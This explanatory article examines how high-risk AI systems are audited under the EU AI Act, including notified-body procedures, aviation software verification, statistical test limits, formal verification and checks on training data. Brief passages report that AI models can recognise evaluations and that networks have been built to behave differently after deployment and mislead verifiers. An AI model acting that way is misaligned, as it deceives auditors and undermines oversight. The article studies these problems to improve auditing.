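Under Article 44 of the draft, a certificate was valid for up to five years, and the notified body could extend it by up to five more after a reassessment. The adopted Act kept the five-year limit for AI in regulated products but reduced it to four years for the uses listed in Annex III, which include face identification.

In the meantime, the notified body periodically audits the company's procedures. It may retest certified systems during these audits but does not have to, and Annex VII sets no frequency for the audits. The notified body can enter the premises where the company designs, develops and tests its systems, and the company must give it all the information it needs. The company must also report any planned change that could affect a system's compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment.

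If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the company corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. Article 45 of the draft required member states to let anyone with a legitimate interest appeal against notified bodies' decisions. A company refused a certificate would clearly qualify, but the draft did not settle whether someone the system had wrongly identified would too. The adopted Act moved the appeal to Article 44(3), which does not specify who may use it.

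The public sees little of this. The company must upload a copy of the certificate to the EU database of high-risk systems, so a visitor to the shopping centre could look up which body certified the system and when the certificate expires. The database does not include the technical documentation or the audit reports. The adopted Act also puts systems for police, migration and border authorities in a section that the public cannot read.

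### Internal control

Most providers of stand-alone systems would instead follow Annex VI, which has three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Annex VI has not changed in substance since the draft.

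| | Outside audit (Annex VII) | Internal control (Annex VI) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Notified body approves or refuses it | Provider verifies it |
| Technical documentation | Notified body examines it | Provider examines it |
| Tests | Provider's tests, plus any that the notified body demands or runs | Provider's tests |
| Outcome | Certificate for a limited period, or a refusal with reasons | Provider's own declaration, with no expiry date |
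| Checks afterwards | Provider's monitoring and periodic audits by the notified body | Provider's monitoring |

Both columns cover the same subjects, so a conscientious provider could learn as much from internal control as from an outside audit. But under internal control, no outsider has to read the file before sale, and none can insist on another test. A company that finds a defect does not have to report a failed assessment, because there is no decision to report. Annex VI also has no retraining rule, although a company whose training data do not comply cannot truthfully sign the declaration.

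Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires only one assessment of the quality management system, with no periodic audits to check whether the company still follows its procedures. The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to a national authority on request, so an outsider may read it eventually, but probably only if something has already gone wrong.

### Why the company and the system both need checking

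The two halves of Annex VII can reveal different kinds of fault. If the notified body tested only the face identification system, the current version might pass, and the company might then release an update that nobody had tested properly. Examining the company's procedures could reveal that it had no rule against this. But a company with good testing rules might still sell a system that performs badly under the lighting in a particular shopping centre. To notice that, someone would have to test the system, or at least read the test results critically.

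Jacobs and colleagues argue that examining only the product is inconclusive for two kinds of AI in particular. Systems that keep learning may get worse after the inspection, and "black-box" systems, whose workings are hard to follow, may behave in ways the inspector did not foresee. In both cases, a lot depends on how the company deals with unexpected behaviour. An auditor can learn this only by examining the company, and has to return later to check whether it does what its documents promise.

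Their employer, the German Accreditation Body, accredits the organisations that would do this work, so it has some institutional interest in thorough outside assessment. The argument is still sound, but it is stronger for systems that keep learning than for systems the provider freezes before sale. A frozen system does not change by itself, so the auditor can infer more about its later behaviour from a test result, at least while the conditions of use stay the same.

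### Products assessed under their own laws

Under Article 43(3), providers of AI in regulated products follow the procedure in the product's own law. Annex VII largely copies module H1, a standard EU procedure in which an outside body examines the manufacturer's quality system and the product's design. Jacobs and colleagues found that the product laws rarely offer H1, and they name the laws on lifts and cableways as exceptions.

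Many products can instead go through procedures that don't require an audit of the quality system. Under modules B and C, for example, an outside body examines a product's design once, and the manufacturer then ensures that each unit matches it. Under modules F and G, an outside body checks the finished products but doesn't have to audit the quality system.

The draft added four provisions of Annex VII to all of these procedures to adapt them to AI. Three let the outside body access data, run further tests and access source code, and the fourth is the rule on retraining. All four concern the system, and none required anyone to assess how the company manages quality. The adopted Act kept this arrangement, so a product with high-risk AI could get less scrutiny in this respect than a program under internal control, whose provider at least has to check its own quality management system.

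Jacobs and colleagues trace the problem to the age of the product laws. They argue that a procedure that is good at finding faults in physical production may be poor at finding threats to fundamental rights. For example, it may miss a system that becomes more biased over time because its decisions influence the data it later learns from. They also warn manufacturers that passing such an assessment does not protect them from product liability claims and often does not show that the product meets every safety requirement.

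The Commission tried to close this gap in its 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, which would have made an assessment of quality management compulsory for AI in regulated products. But the proposal also deleted the sentence that contained the four provisions on data, tests, code and retraining. Some product laws allow module H, under which the outside body assesses only the manufacturer's quality system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the proposal would have created the opposite gap, because under module H an outside body could have approved the company's procedures without testing or inspecting the AI system.

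### The new Article 43(3)

The European Parliament and Council avoided both gaps in the final text of the 2026 amendment. Article 43(3) now requires an assessment of the quality management system and keeps the provisions on data access, further tests, access to the model and retraining. It also applies point 5 of Annex VII, which requires the periodic audits. The table shows which parts of Annex VII each version of Article 43(3) applies to AI in regulated products.

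| Part of Annex VII | Draft and adopted Act | Commission's 2025 proposal | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of quality management (point 3) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data, tests, and code or model (points 4.3 to 4.5) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retraining after a failure over training data (point 4.6) | Yes | No | Yes |

The change to the first part of Article 43(3) could mean considerable extra work for some manufacturers, although Recital 18 of the amendment calls it a "technical correction". A company that previously needed only one examination of its design under modules B and C will also need approval of its quality management for the AI, followed by periodic audits. To limit duplication, the recital allows a company to include the AI procedures in the quality system it already has under product law, if the assessment covers both.

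The change does not cover machinery, which is no longer under Article 43, although the Commission must reflect Article 17 in the AI rules it adds to machinery law. It is also unclear how the new wording applies to a manufacturer that avoids an outside check by following harmonised standards. The provisions taken from Annex VII give tasks to a notified body, which such a manufacturer does not have. Article 43(3) requires the quality management assessment but does not specify who should carry it out without a notified body.

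### Proposed working procedures

Annex VII leaves much of the method to the auditor. For example, it does not specify how many records to check or how large a test should be. Researchers have proposed more detailed procedures, mostly before the Act was final.

Luciano Floridi and colleagues published one of the first audit procedures, called capAI, in 2022. Jacobs and colleagues describe it as a framework for assessing how an organisation governs its AI and puts ethical requirements into practice. Its main part is an internal review that follows a system from design to retirement. The organisation also fills in a summary sheet for the EU database and can publish a scorecard for customers and others. capAI thus sets an order for examining the subjects the Act lists. It also covers ethical questions that a company could leave out of a purely legal check, such as which values the system is meant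 to serve.

In 2024, Eva Thelisson and Himanshu Verma studied the version of the Act that the Council had agreed in late 2022. They found that it gave little guidance on how to carry out an assessment or monitor a system in practice, and they proposed tools for doing so.

Both proposals rely on earlier versions of the Act, and Jacobs and colleagues note that neither looks in detail at how product law determines which procedure applies. They are therefore more useful to the maker of a recruitment program than to the maker of a medical device. Neither has legal force. A company that follows capAI may produce a better file, but it does not gain the legal presumption that comes with following harmonised standards.

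## Why can a learned system not be tested like conventional software?

Engineers can test conventional software against written requirements and trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. A learned system can have requirements too, but no particular part of its code corresponds to them, so testing it mostly means running it on examples and counting the errors. This evidence is statistical and usually much weaker for rare cases than for common ones. The draft accepts evidence of this kind. Article 9(7) (9(8)) requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they define in advance, but it sets no figures.

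### How aviation checks conventional software

Aircraft are outside the Act's assessment procedure, but aviation has some of the strictest methods for checking software. Its main guidance document is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that the guidance consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that a developer has met them. How much evidence the developer needs depends on the harm a failure could do, which is graded on five levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

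Suppose a program must warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The developers first write a high-level requirement: warn the crew if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is not down. They then write a low-level requirement that is precise enough to program from, and a programmer turns it into code:

`if height < 1000 and gear_not_down then warn`

Reviewers must be able to trace a requirement to the line of code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

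The tests come from the requirements, not from the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to the previous version of the standard, explains that people who write tests by reading the code tend to treat whatever it does as correct, and they cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

Tests based on requirements can miss code that no requirement covers. Developers therefore also measure structural coverage, or how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. If some code never runs during testing, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something unintended.

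The standard uses stricter coverage measures at higher levels. The table shows four possible tests of the landing gear warning, and what would happen if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

| Test | Below 1,000 feet | Gear not down | Correct result | Result with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | No | No | Silence | Silence |
| 3 | Yes | No | Silence | Warning |
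| 4 | No | Yes | Silence | Warning |

Test 1 runs every statement, which satisfies the measure for level C but does not reveal the mistake. Level B also requires each decision to come out both ways. Test 1 and any one of the others would satisfy this, so a developer who chose test 2 would still miss the mistake. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1, 3 and 4 do this, and they reveal the mistake.

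This measure is a compromise. It generally requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that some airborne code has more than 36 conditions in a single decision. With 36 conditions, testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while this measure requires as few as 37 tests.

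### Where the method breaks down

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined how far a neural network that spots runway debris in camera images could meet DO-178C's objectives if the developer trained it in advance and then froze it. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, they report problems with tracing, review and coverage.

The developer can still write a high-level requirement, for example that the system must find 99 per cent of pieces of debris wider than five centimetres. But nobody can write the low-level requirement, because nobody knows how to define debris in terms of pixel values. Training examples take its place. Even if they are all labelled correctly, they specify the right answer only for the images they contain, and the network's answer for any other image depends on how it generalises from them.

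A reviewer has nothing to trace when there is no written rule. The code that runs a neural network mostly does simple arithmetic, and the same code could recognise birds instead of debris if the developer loaded different weights. Everything specific to debris is in the weights, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to link their values to particular functions. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about linking learned parameters to requirements, and *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this as a gap in the current certification process.

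Reading the program does not help much either. Even if the code is perfect, a reviewer cannot tell from a list of a million weights whether the network mistakes shadows for debris. When software's behaviour depends on a separate data file, such as a configuration table, DO-178C requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues judge this impossible for large networks that people cannot understand.

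In the landing gear program, full structural coverage at level A shows that the tests have tried each condition, but in a learned system it may show only that someone has run the program once. The simple formula for ranking job applicants has no branches, so scoring one applicant runs all of it. Much the same is true of a large neural network. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage".

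In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates, as a better measure than coverage of lines of code. But activating a unit does not check any particular requirement, because a unit is not a rule. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that raising neuron coverage could make a set of tests detect fewer defects and use less natural inputs. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that AI auditing lacks the established tools and metrics that software auditors have.

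Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to certify some networks under the existing rules. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirement, which ordinary code then implements. The network cannot meet all the objectives for low-level requirements, but those objectives do not apply at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. This is sensible for low-risk uses, but it would not help much with the systems in Annex III, which are listed because their errors can do serious harm.

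The aviation industry has been developing a separate standard for machine learning. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis that the industry's standards bodies published in April 2021, examines why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. An August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the new standard.

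### When nobody knows the right answer

A tester needs a way to decide whether an output is correct. Software engineers call this an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the test oracle problem. For the landing gear warning, the written requirement is the oracle. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that auditors of conventional systems can compare outputs with answers that follow from business requirements. AI systems are not designed to produce a single answer defined in advance.

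How hard it is to establish the correct output depends on the task. An auditor of a face identification system can use photographs of people whose identity is known. For software that looks for tumours, the reference may be the judgement of radiologists, who sometimes disagree, or a biopsy, which only some patients have. Applicant ranking is harder still, because past records show whom recruiters invited to interview, but the employer never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

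Even with good records, auditors can disagree about what counts as correct. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that the program was fair by another measure, because a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending in each group. An auditing tool supported both claims, because each side used a different specification of fairness.

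An auditor could avoid such disputes by testing the system only against the developer's own definition of quality, but Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pragmatic auditing* that this cannot reveal the developer's blind spots. They suggest that the developer set out a structured argument for why the system is good enough, so that the auditor can challenge its assumptions and evidence. Auditors can also design their own tests, though this makes audits harder to compare.

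Testers can partly work around a missing oracle by checking how outputs relate to each other, a technique called metamorphic testing. An auditor may not know what score an applicant deserves, but can change only the name on the application and see whether the score changes. If it does, something is probably wrong. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a program that gave every applicant the same score would also pass.

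### What a clean run of tests proves

If the auditor does have an oracle, simple statistics show how much a set of tests can establish. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of all cases. The chance that it passes one randomly chosen test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, the auditor sets this chance to 5 per cent:

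(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

This value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the system would pass every test less than 5 per cent of the time. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the shopping centre's system would still make 20 errors a day.

The result is much weaker for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 tests involved women over 70, the upper bound for that group is about 4.9 per cent. To lower it to 0.1 per cent, the auditor would need about 3,000 tests on women over 70. If they made up 2 per cent of the cases, a random sample would need about 150,000 people to include that many, so it would be better to recruit them specifically.

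Most learned systems fail some tests, and their failure rate is harder to estimate for groups with few test cases. Suppose tumour software misses 150 of 3,000 tumours, or 5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 4 to 6 per cent. If it misses 3 of 60 tumours in one group of patients, the observed rate is also 5 per cent, but the interval runs from about 1 to 14 per cent. The software could therefore be much worse for those patients without the test revealing it.

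These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Photographs of the same 100 people are not 3,000 independent tests, even if there are 3,000 of them. If a company tests its face identification system on passport photographs, the result gives no bound for images from ceiling cameras, however many photographs it uses. The auditor has to find out how the company chose its test cases and where customers will use the system. Even a representative test can become outdated if conditions change.

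The calculation is also invalid if the company keeps retraining the system until it passes the same 3,000 cases. The auditor would then need new ones.

Conventional software also needs realistic tests, but the code can help an engineer judge how it handles inputs between the tested ones. An engineer who has tested a landing gear warning at 500 and 900 feet can read the code and see that it treats 700 feet the same way. With a neural network, correct answers on two similar images do not guarantee a correct answer on a third.

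### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two learned systems can have the same test score and still behave differently in use. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same kind of model several times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as some of the starting weights. The models did about equally well on ordinary test sets but differed more on tests of particular weaknesses. For example, models that detected eye disease from photographs of the retina varied more in accuracy when the images came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

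The training data and the usual test score do not determine which of many possible models a developer will get, a problem D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification. They recommended additional tests designed around the intended use. Ema and colleagues also list randomness in training among the difficulties for auditors. An auditor therefore needs to test the exact version the company will sell. A good result for an earlier version is weaker evidence, even if the company used the same data and method for both.

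Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas later argued in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that developers who can choose between equally accurate models can pursue other aims, such as reducing discrimination, without losing accuracy. But having several such models also makes some decisions look arbitrary, because one version of a recruitment program might reject an applicant whom an equally accurate version would have accepted.

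Test results can also mislead if a system behaves differently during a test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed its cars to recognise official tests and reduce emissions during them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading general-purpose AI models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Monitoring the model after release may not fully make up for this, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening.

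### The objection that no software can be fully tested

Conventional software cannot be tested exhaustively either. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot show that software meets the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. A common target in aviation is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same reasoning as above, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a program meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is around 340,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

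Testing is only part of the evidence for conventional software, which also includes requirements, tracing, review and structural coverage. These other methods don't show that the software meets the target, because they do not measure a failure rate. Following DO-178C, for example, does not prove that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours. Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality, and that this partly explains why the industry relies on structural coverage. The other evidence does give a reason to expect untested cases to resemble tested ones, because the same rule covers both and someone has read it.

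The comparison with aviation can also make the difference between learned and conventional software look larger than it usually is. A company that wrote a conventional program to rank job applicants would probably not follow a standard as strict as DO-178C. It might have few written requirements and no coverage analysis. An auditor could still read the program's rules, which is an advantage, but much of the other evidence would be missing.

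The number of tests needed also depends on the acceptable error rate. Nobody expects a recruitment program to make only one mistake in a billion decisions, and if an error rate of 1 in 100 were acceptable, a few thousand suitable tests could provide useful evidence. For many systems in Annex III, the main difficulty is therefore agreeing on what counts as an error and finding test cases that represent the people affected, including those in small groups.

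### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can supply some of the evidence that tests cannot, because it uses mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property for every input in a given range. For example, if one unit of a neural network computes max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, its output must be between 1 and 4. A verification tool can carry such ranges through the whole network. If they become too wide to prove anything, the tool divides the problem into smaller parts and repeats the calculation. It may prove the property or find a counterexample, but it may also run out of time.

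An early success in verification involved experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The networks that Guy Katz and colleagues studied in *Reluplex* (2017) each had 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Because there were so few inputs, engineers could write rules that covered many situations at once. For most of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that if another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network would never advise that there was no conflict. They also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so the time it takes may grow very quickly with the size of the network.

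Tools have since become much faster. Developers compare them in an annual competition, which a tool called α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The tools can now prove some properties of much larger networks, including image classifiers. A typical property is that changing an image's pixels by less than a set amount will not alter the network's answer. For the face identification system, such a proof might show that slight camera noise in a particular visitor's photograph could not cause a false match. But the proof would cover only that photograph and small variations of it, not the next visitor's photograph.

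Verification could be more useful for a small recruitment program with only a few inputs. An auditor might be able to prove that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the score by more than a set amount, for any combination of the other inputs within their permitted ranges. No ordinary test set could cover all those combinations. The proof would still not rule out discrimination through information related to sex, such as a career break for childcare.

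A proof about a network may also fail to hold for the system that a customer runs. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which a machine does the arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity (2025) built networks that detected such differences and used them to behave differently after deployment. They misled every verifier they tested. They designed these networks to deceive, so an honest provider is unlikely to create one by accident, but an auditor cannot always assume honesty.

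Faster tools would let auditors verify larger networks and wider ranges of inputs. But someone must first state the desired property mathematically. This is possible for a rule such as "a small change in brightness must not change the result". It is much harder for "the software finds tumours", because nobody has exactly defined a tumour in terms of the pixels in a scan.

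## How can an auditor check the data a system learned from?

A program that learns from past applications can pick up mistakes from its examples, and reading its code will not reveal them. An auditor has a better chance of finding the cause in the data. The auditor also needs to check the test data, because errors there distort the figures the auditor relies on.

### What Article 10 demands

Article 10(3) of the draft required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Article 10(2) also required the provider to examine the data for possible biases and gaps, and to state its assumptions about what the data measure.

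Critics objected that no real data set could meet this standard. Liza (2022), in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, quotes an earlier comment that for medical robots, which encounter rare diseases and unusual anatomy, "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill". Liza adds that no theory can predict how many examples a neural network needs, so nobody can determine whether a data set is complete. This is a good argument against the literal wording, but a developer can still test whether more data would help by training on 2,000, 4,000 and then 8,000 applications and checking whether accuracy is still rising.

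The adopted wording, which the European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces with the 2026 changes, requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors and complete as possible "in view of the intended purpose". Recital 67 of the adopted Act extends this to labels, the recorded answers that a system learns to predict. A provider can meet this softer standard, but the auditor now has to judge how much checking was possible.

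Harmonised standards are supposed to help with that judgement. James Davenport, who leads the European working group on data and bias, wrote in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) that the drafts covered the collection, labelling and maintenance of data. He was still asking for help with the section on measuring bias.

### Origin and consent

The adopted Act added a duty to document where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. An auditor of the applicant-ranking program would ask which employers supplied the 10,000 applications and what they had told the applicants, who may not have expected their applications to train a commercial product. The company needs a legal basis for this reuse, such as consent, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

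Data can circulate for years before anyone checks it for personal information. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited 400,000 scanned documents that researchers have used since 2015 to train and test software that sorts documents by type. The documents came from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Almost 16,000 contained sensitive personal data, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. When Larson and Leach replaced these details with invented ones, none of a classifier's predictions on 445 résumés changed. Developers can therefore sometimes remove personal data with little effect on a system's performance.

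Records of where the data came from help an auditor decide whether the company may use the data and what problems to expect. They do not show that the data are accurate, and an auditor would struggle to prove that the company had used no other source.

### Sampling against the intended population

The auditor can compare the people in the data with the people customers will use the system on. In *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods*, Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal (2022) consider this kind of comparison essential for controlling bias.

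Suppose the 10,000 applications were for office jobs and only 5 per cent came from people over 50, while 30 per cent of the supermarket chain's applicants are over 50. If the program agrees with recruiters on 92 per cent of younger applicants and 70 per cent of older ones, its overall accuracy is about 91 per cent on the company's data but would be about 85 per cent at the supermarket.

The comparison reveals a mismatch but not how much it affects accuracy. The documents Larson and Leach audited came from one industry and mostly dated from the 1950s to 2006. Models trained on images of these pages lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from other sources, but models that used the text lost only 3 to 4. An auditor who finds a mismatch therefore needs test results from the new setting.

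It can also be hard to decide which population the data should represent. If women rarely apply to a company because it has a reputation for rejecting them, data that match its past applicants will contain few women. A provider with many customers may have more than one intended population.

### Label accuracy

The usual way to find wrong labels is to have a model flag suspicious ones and people check them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did this for ten widely used collections of images, text and sound in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They flagged examples where a model's prediction conflicted with the label, and showed each one they checked to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

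About half of the labels the model flagged were wrong. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in a test set were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for a collection of quick drawings. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the examples the model had not flagged.

In the two image collections that Northcutt and colleagues studied further, correcting the labels did not change which models scored best. But larger models were more likely to reproduce the wrong labels. In data with more errors, a company could therefore choose the worse model because it scored higher.

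This method works poorly if the errors follow a pattern. Larson and Leach explain that a model trained on consistently wrong labels learns to agree with them, so it doesn't flag them. Larson and Leach instead had seven student volunteers check all 400,000 documents, which took about two years. About 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31 per cent for letters, many of which were really memos. The best published model matches the original labels 98.8 per cent of the time, so it must be reproducing most of the errors.

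Another team might have found a somewhat different error rate, because the original collection had no written criteria for its categories. Larson and Leach had to write their own, and their volunteers did not always agree on how to apply them.

Few auditors have two years for a full review, but a sample can be nearly as good. When the same researchers checked 16,000 documents earlier, they found an error rate less than one percentage point below that of the full review. If about 5 per cent of labels are wrong, a random sample of about 1,800 is enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. A sample of difficult cases would be misleading. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that when researchers built image collections by keeping the pictures that models got wrong, they also gathered mislabelled pictures.

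Each label in the applicant-ranking program's training data records whether a recruiter invited the applicant to interview. The auditor can check a sample of labels against the employers' calendars and letters. This would catch clerical errors, but not recruiters' bad decisions.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can be accurate and still be a poor measure of what the system is supposed to predict. A well-known example is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted future healthcare costs instead.

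In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

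The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who tested it only against the cost labels could have passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had the program's inputs, scores and objective as well as separate data on patients' health. According to the news site Healthcare Dive, a simulated version that used a measure of health cut the bias by 84 per cent.

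An auditor may not need the whole data set to detect such a problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method on a similar case with 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. That was enough to identify which of three labels produced the least bias. But the method needs each patient's race and an alternative label.

For job applicants, there is rarely a good alternative to using past decisions as the label. Performance reviews cover only the people the employer hired, and they may also be biased. Yet there is strong evidence that past decisions are a poor standard. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites an American experiment in which identical résumés received 50 per cent more callbacks with white-sounding names than with African American-sounding ones. *Mitigating Label Bias with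 Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) finds that models trained on past evaluations can amplify the bias in those evaluations as well as inherit it. An auditor should therefore ask the provider to justify its choice of label before checking the labels for recording errors.

### Leakage between training and test data

A test overstates a system's accuracy if the answers were in the training data. This can happen when the test and training data contain near-duplicates. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 test applications come from people who had applied before with nearly the same CV, and the earlier versions are in the training data. If the system is right in 98 per cent of those cases and 80 per cent of the others, its test score will be about 85 per cent, but 80 per cent is the better estimate of its accuracy for new applicants.

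Larson and Leach found that 35.2 per cent of their test documents, and 57.6 per cent of the résumés among them, had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. For each test document, they used a fast comparison to find the ten most similar training documents, then compared the images and text of each pair in detail. They counted two copies of the same form as near-duplicates even if people had filled them in differently, because the layout reveals the type of document. In a trial on pairs they had judged by hand, the method made no false matches but missed about one duplicate in six, so the real overlap is probably higher.

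A search for identical files would have missed most of this. The draft European data standard that Davenport described calls for "semantic independence" of test data, which suggests that different file names are not enough. For the hiring program, the company could put all of each person's applications in either the training data or the test data, not both, and test on applications from a later year.

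The data can also contain clues that give away the answer. Stamped codes from the tobacco lawsuits appear on 92 per cent of the documents, and a program given only features of these codes could identify the document type 69 per cent of the time. A hiring program might similarly learn from a reference number that the personnel department assigns only to shortlisted applicants. An auditor can ask when each piece of information entered the record, but may miss a clue that nobody thought to look for.

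Data faults can also offset each other's effect on a test score, so a believable score is not evidence of sound data. Duplicates tend to raise the score, while wrong labels can lower it. When Larson and Leach corrected all the faults they had found and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

### Stand-ins for protected traits

Deleting applicants' sex from the data does not stop a program from discriminating by sex. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* mentions a model at Amazon that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Researchers call such a word a proxy for sex, and a postcode can similarly be a proxy for ethnicity.

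An auditor can look for inputs that stand in for a trait such as sex by training a second program to guess the trait from the other inputs. If half the applicants are women and this program guesses sex correctly 85 per cent of the time, the inputs contain stand-ins. This test doesn't show whether the hiring program uses them, so the auditor also has to change the suspected inputs and see whether the hiring program's scores change.

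*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a tool that neutralises the inputs suspected of standing in for protected traits and recalculates each applicant's score. Correcting the decisions the tool flagged made selection rates considerably more equal, but not equal enough to meet the legal benchmark. Inputs that counted as merit were also correlated with protected traits.

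A provider cannot simply delete every input correlated with a trait like age, because some of these inputs, such as years of experience, may matter for the job. However, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* cites research in which removing selected inputs improved predictions of the true outcome when the labels were biased.

### Gaps for small groups

Article 10(2)(g) (10(2)(h)) requires the provider to identify gaps in the data and how to address them. An auditor can start by counting. If 3 per cent of the 10,000 applicants have a disability, that is 300 people. If one in ten of them is over 60, the data include only 30 disabled applicants over 60, and a random test set of 1,000 would contain about three. Three people are too few for a useful test, so the company would have to collect more examples or warn its customers about the gap.

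More examples do not help if the measurements are less accurate for one group. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Their accuracy varies between racial groups because of differences in skin. A medical data set could include plenty of patients from each group and still contain biased readings.

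### When finding bias requires sensitive data

Auditors can count the members of a group only if the data record who belongs to it, and the law restricts some of the records they need. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) calls this a dilemma, because developers are supposed to check for discrimination based on traits they generally may not record. Age and sex are not special categories, so it is legally easier to check the hiring program for bias against women than against ethnic minorities.

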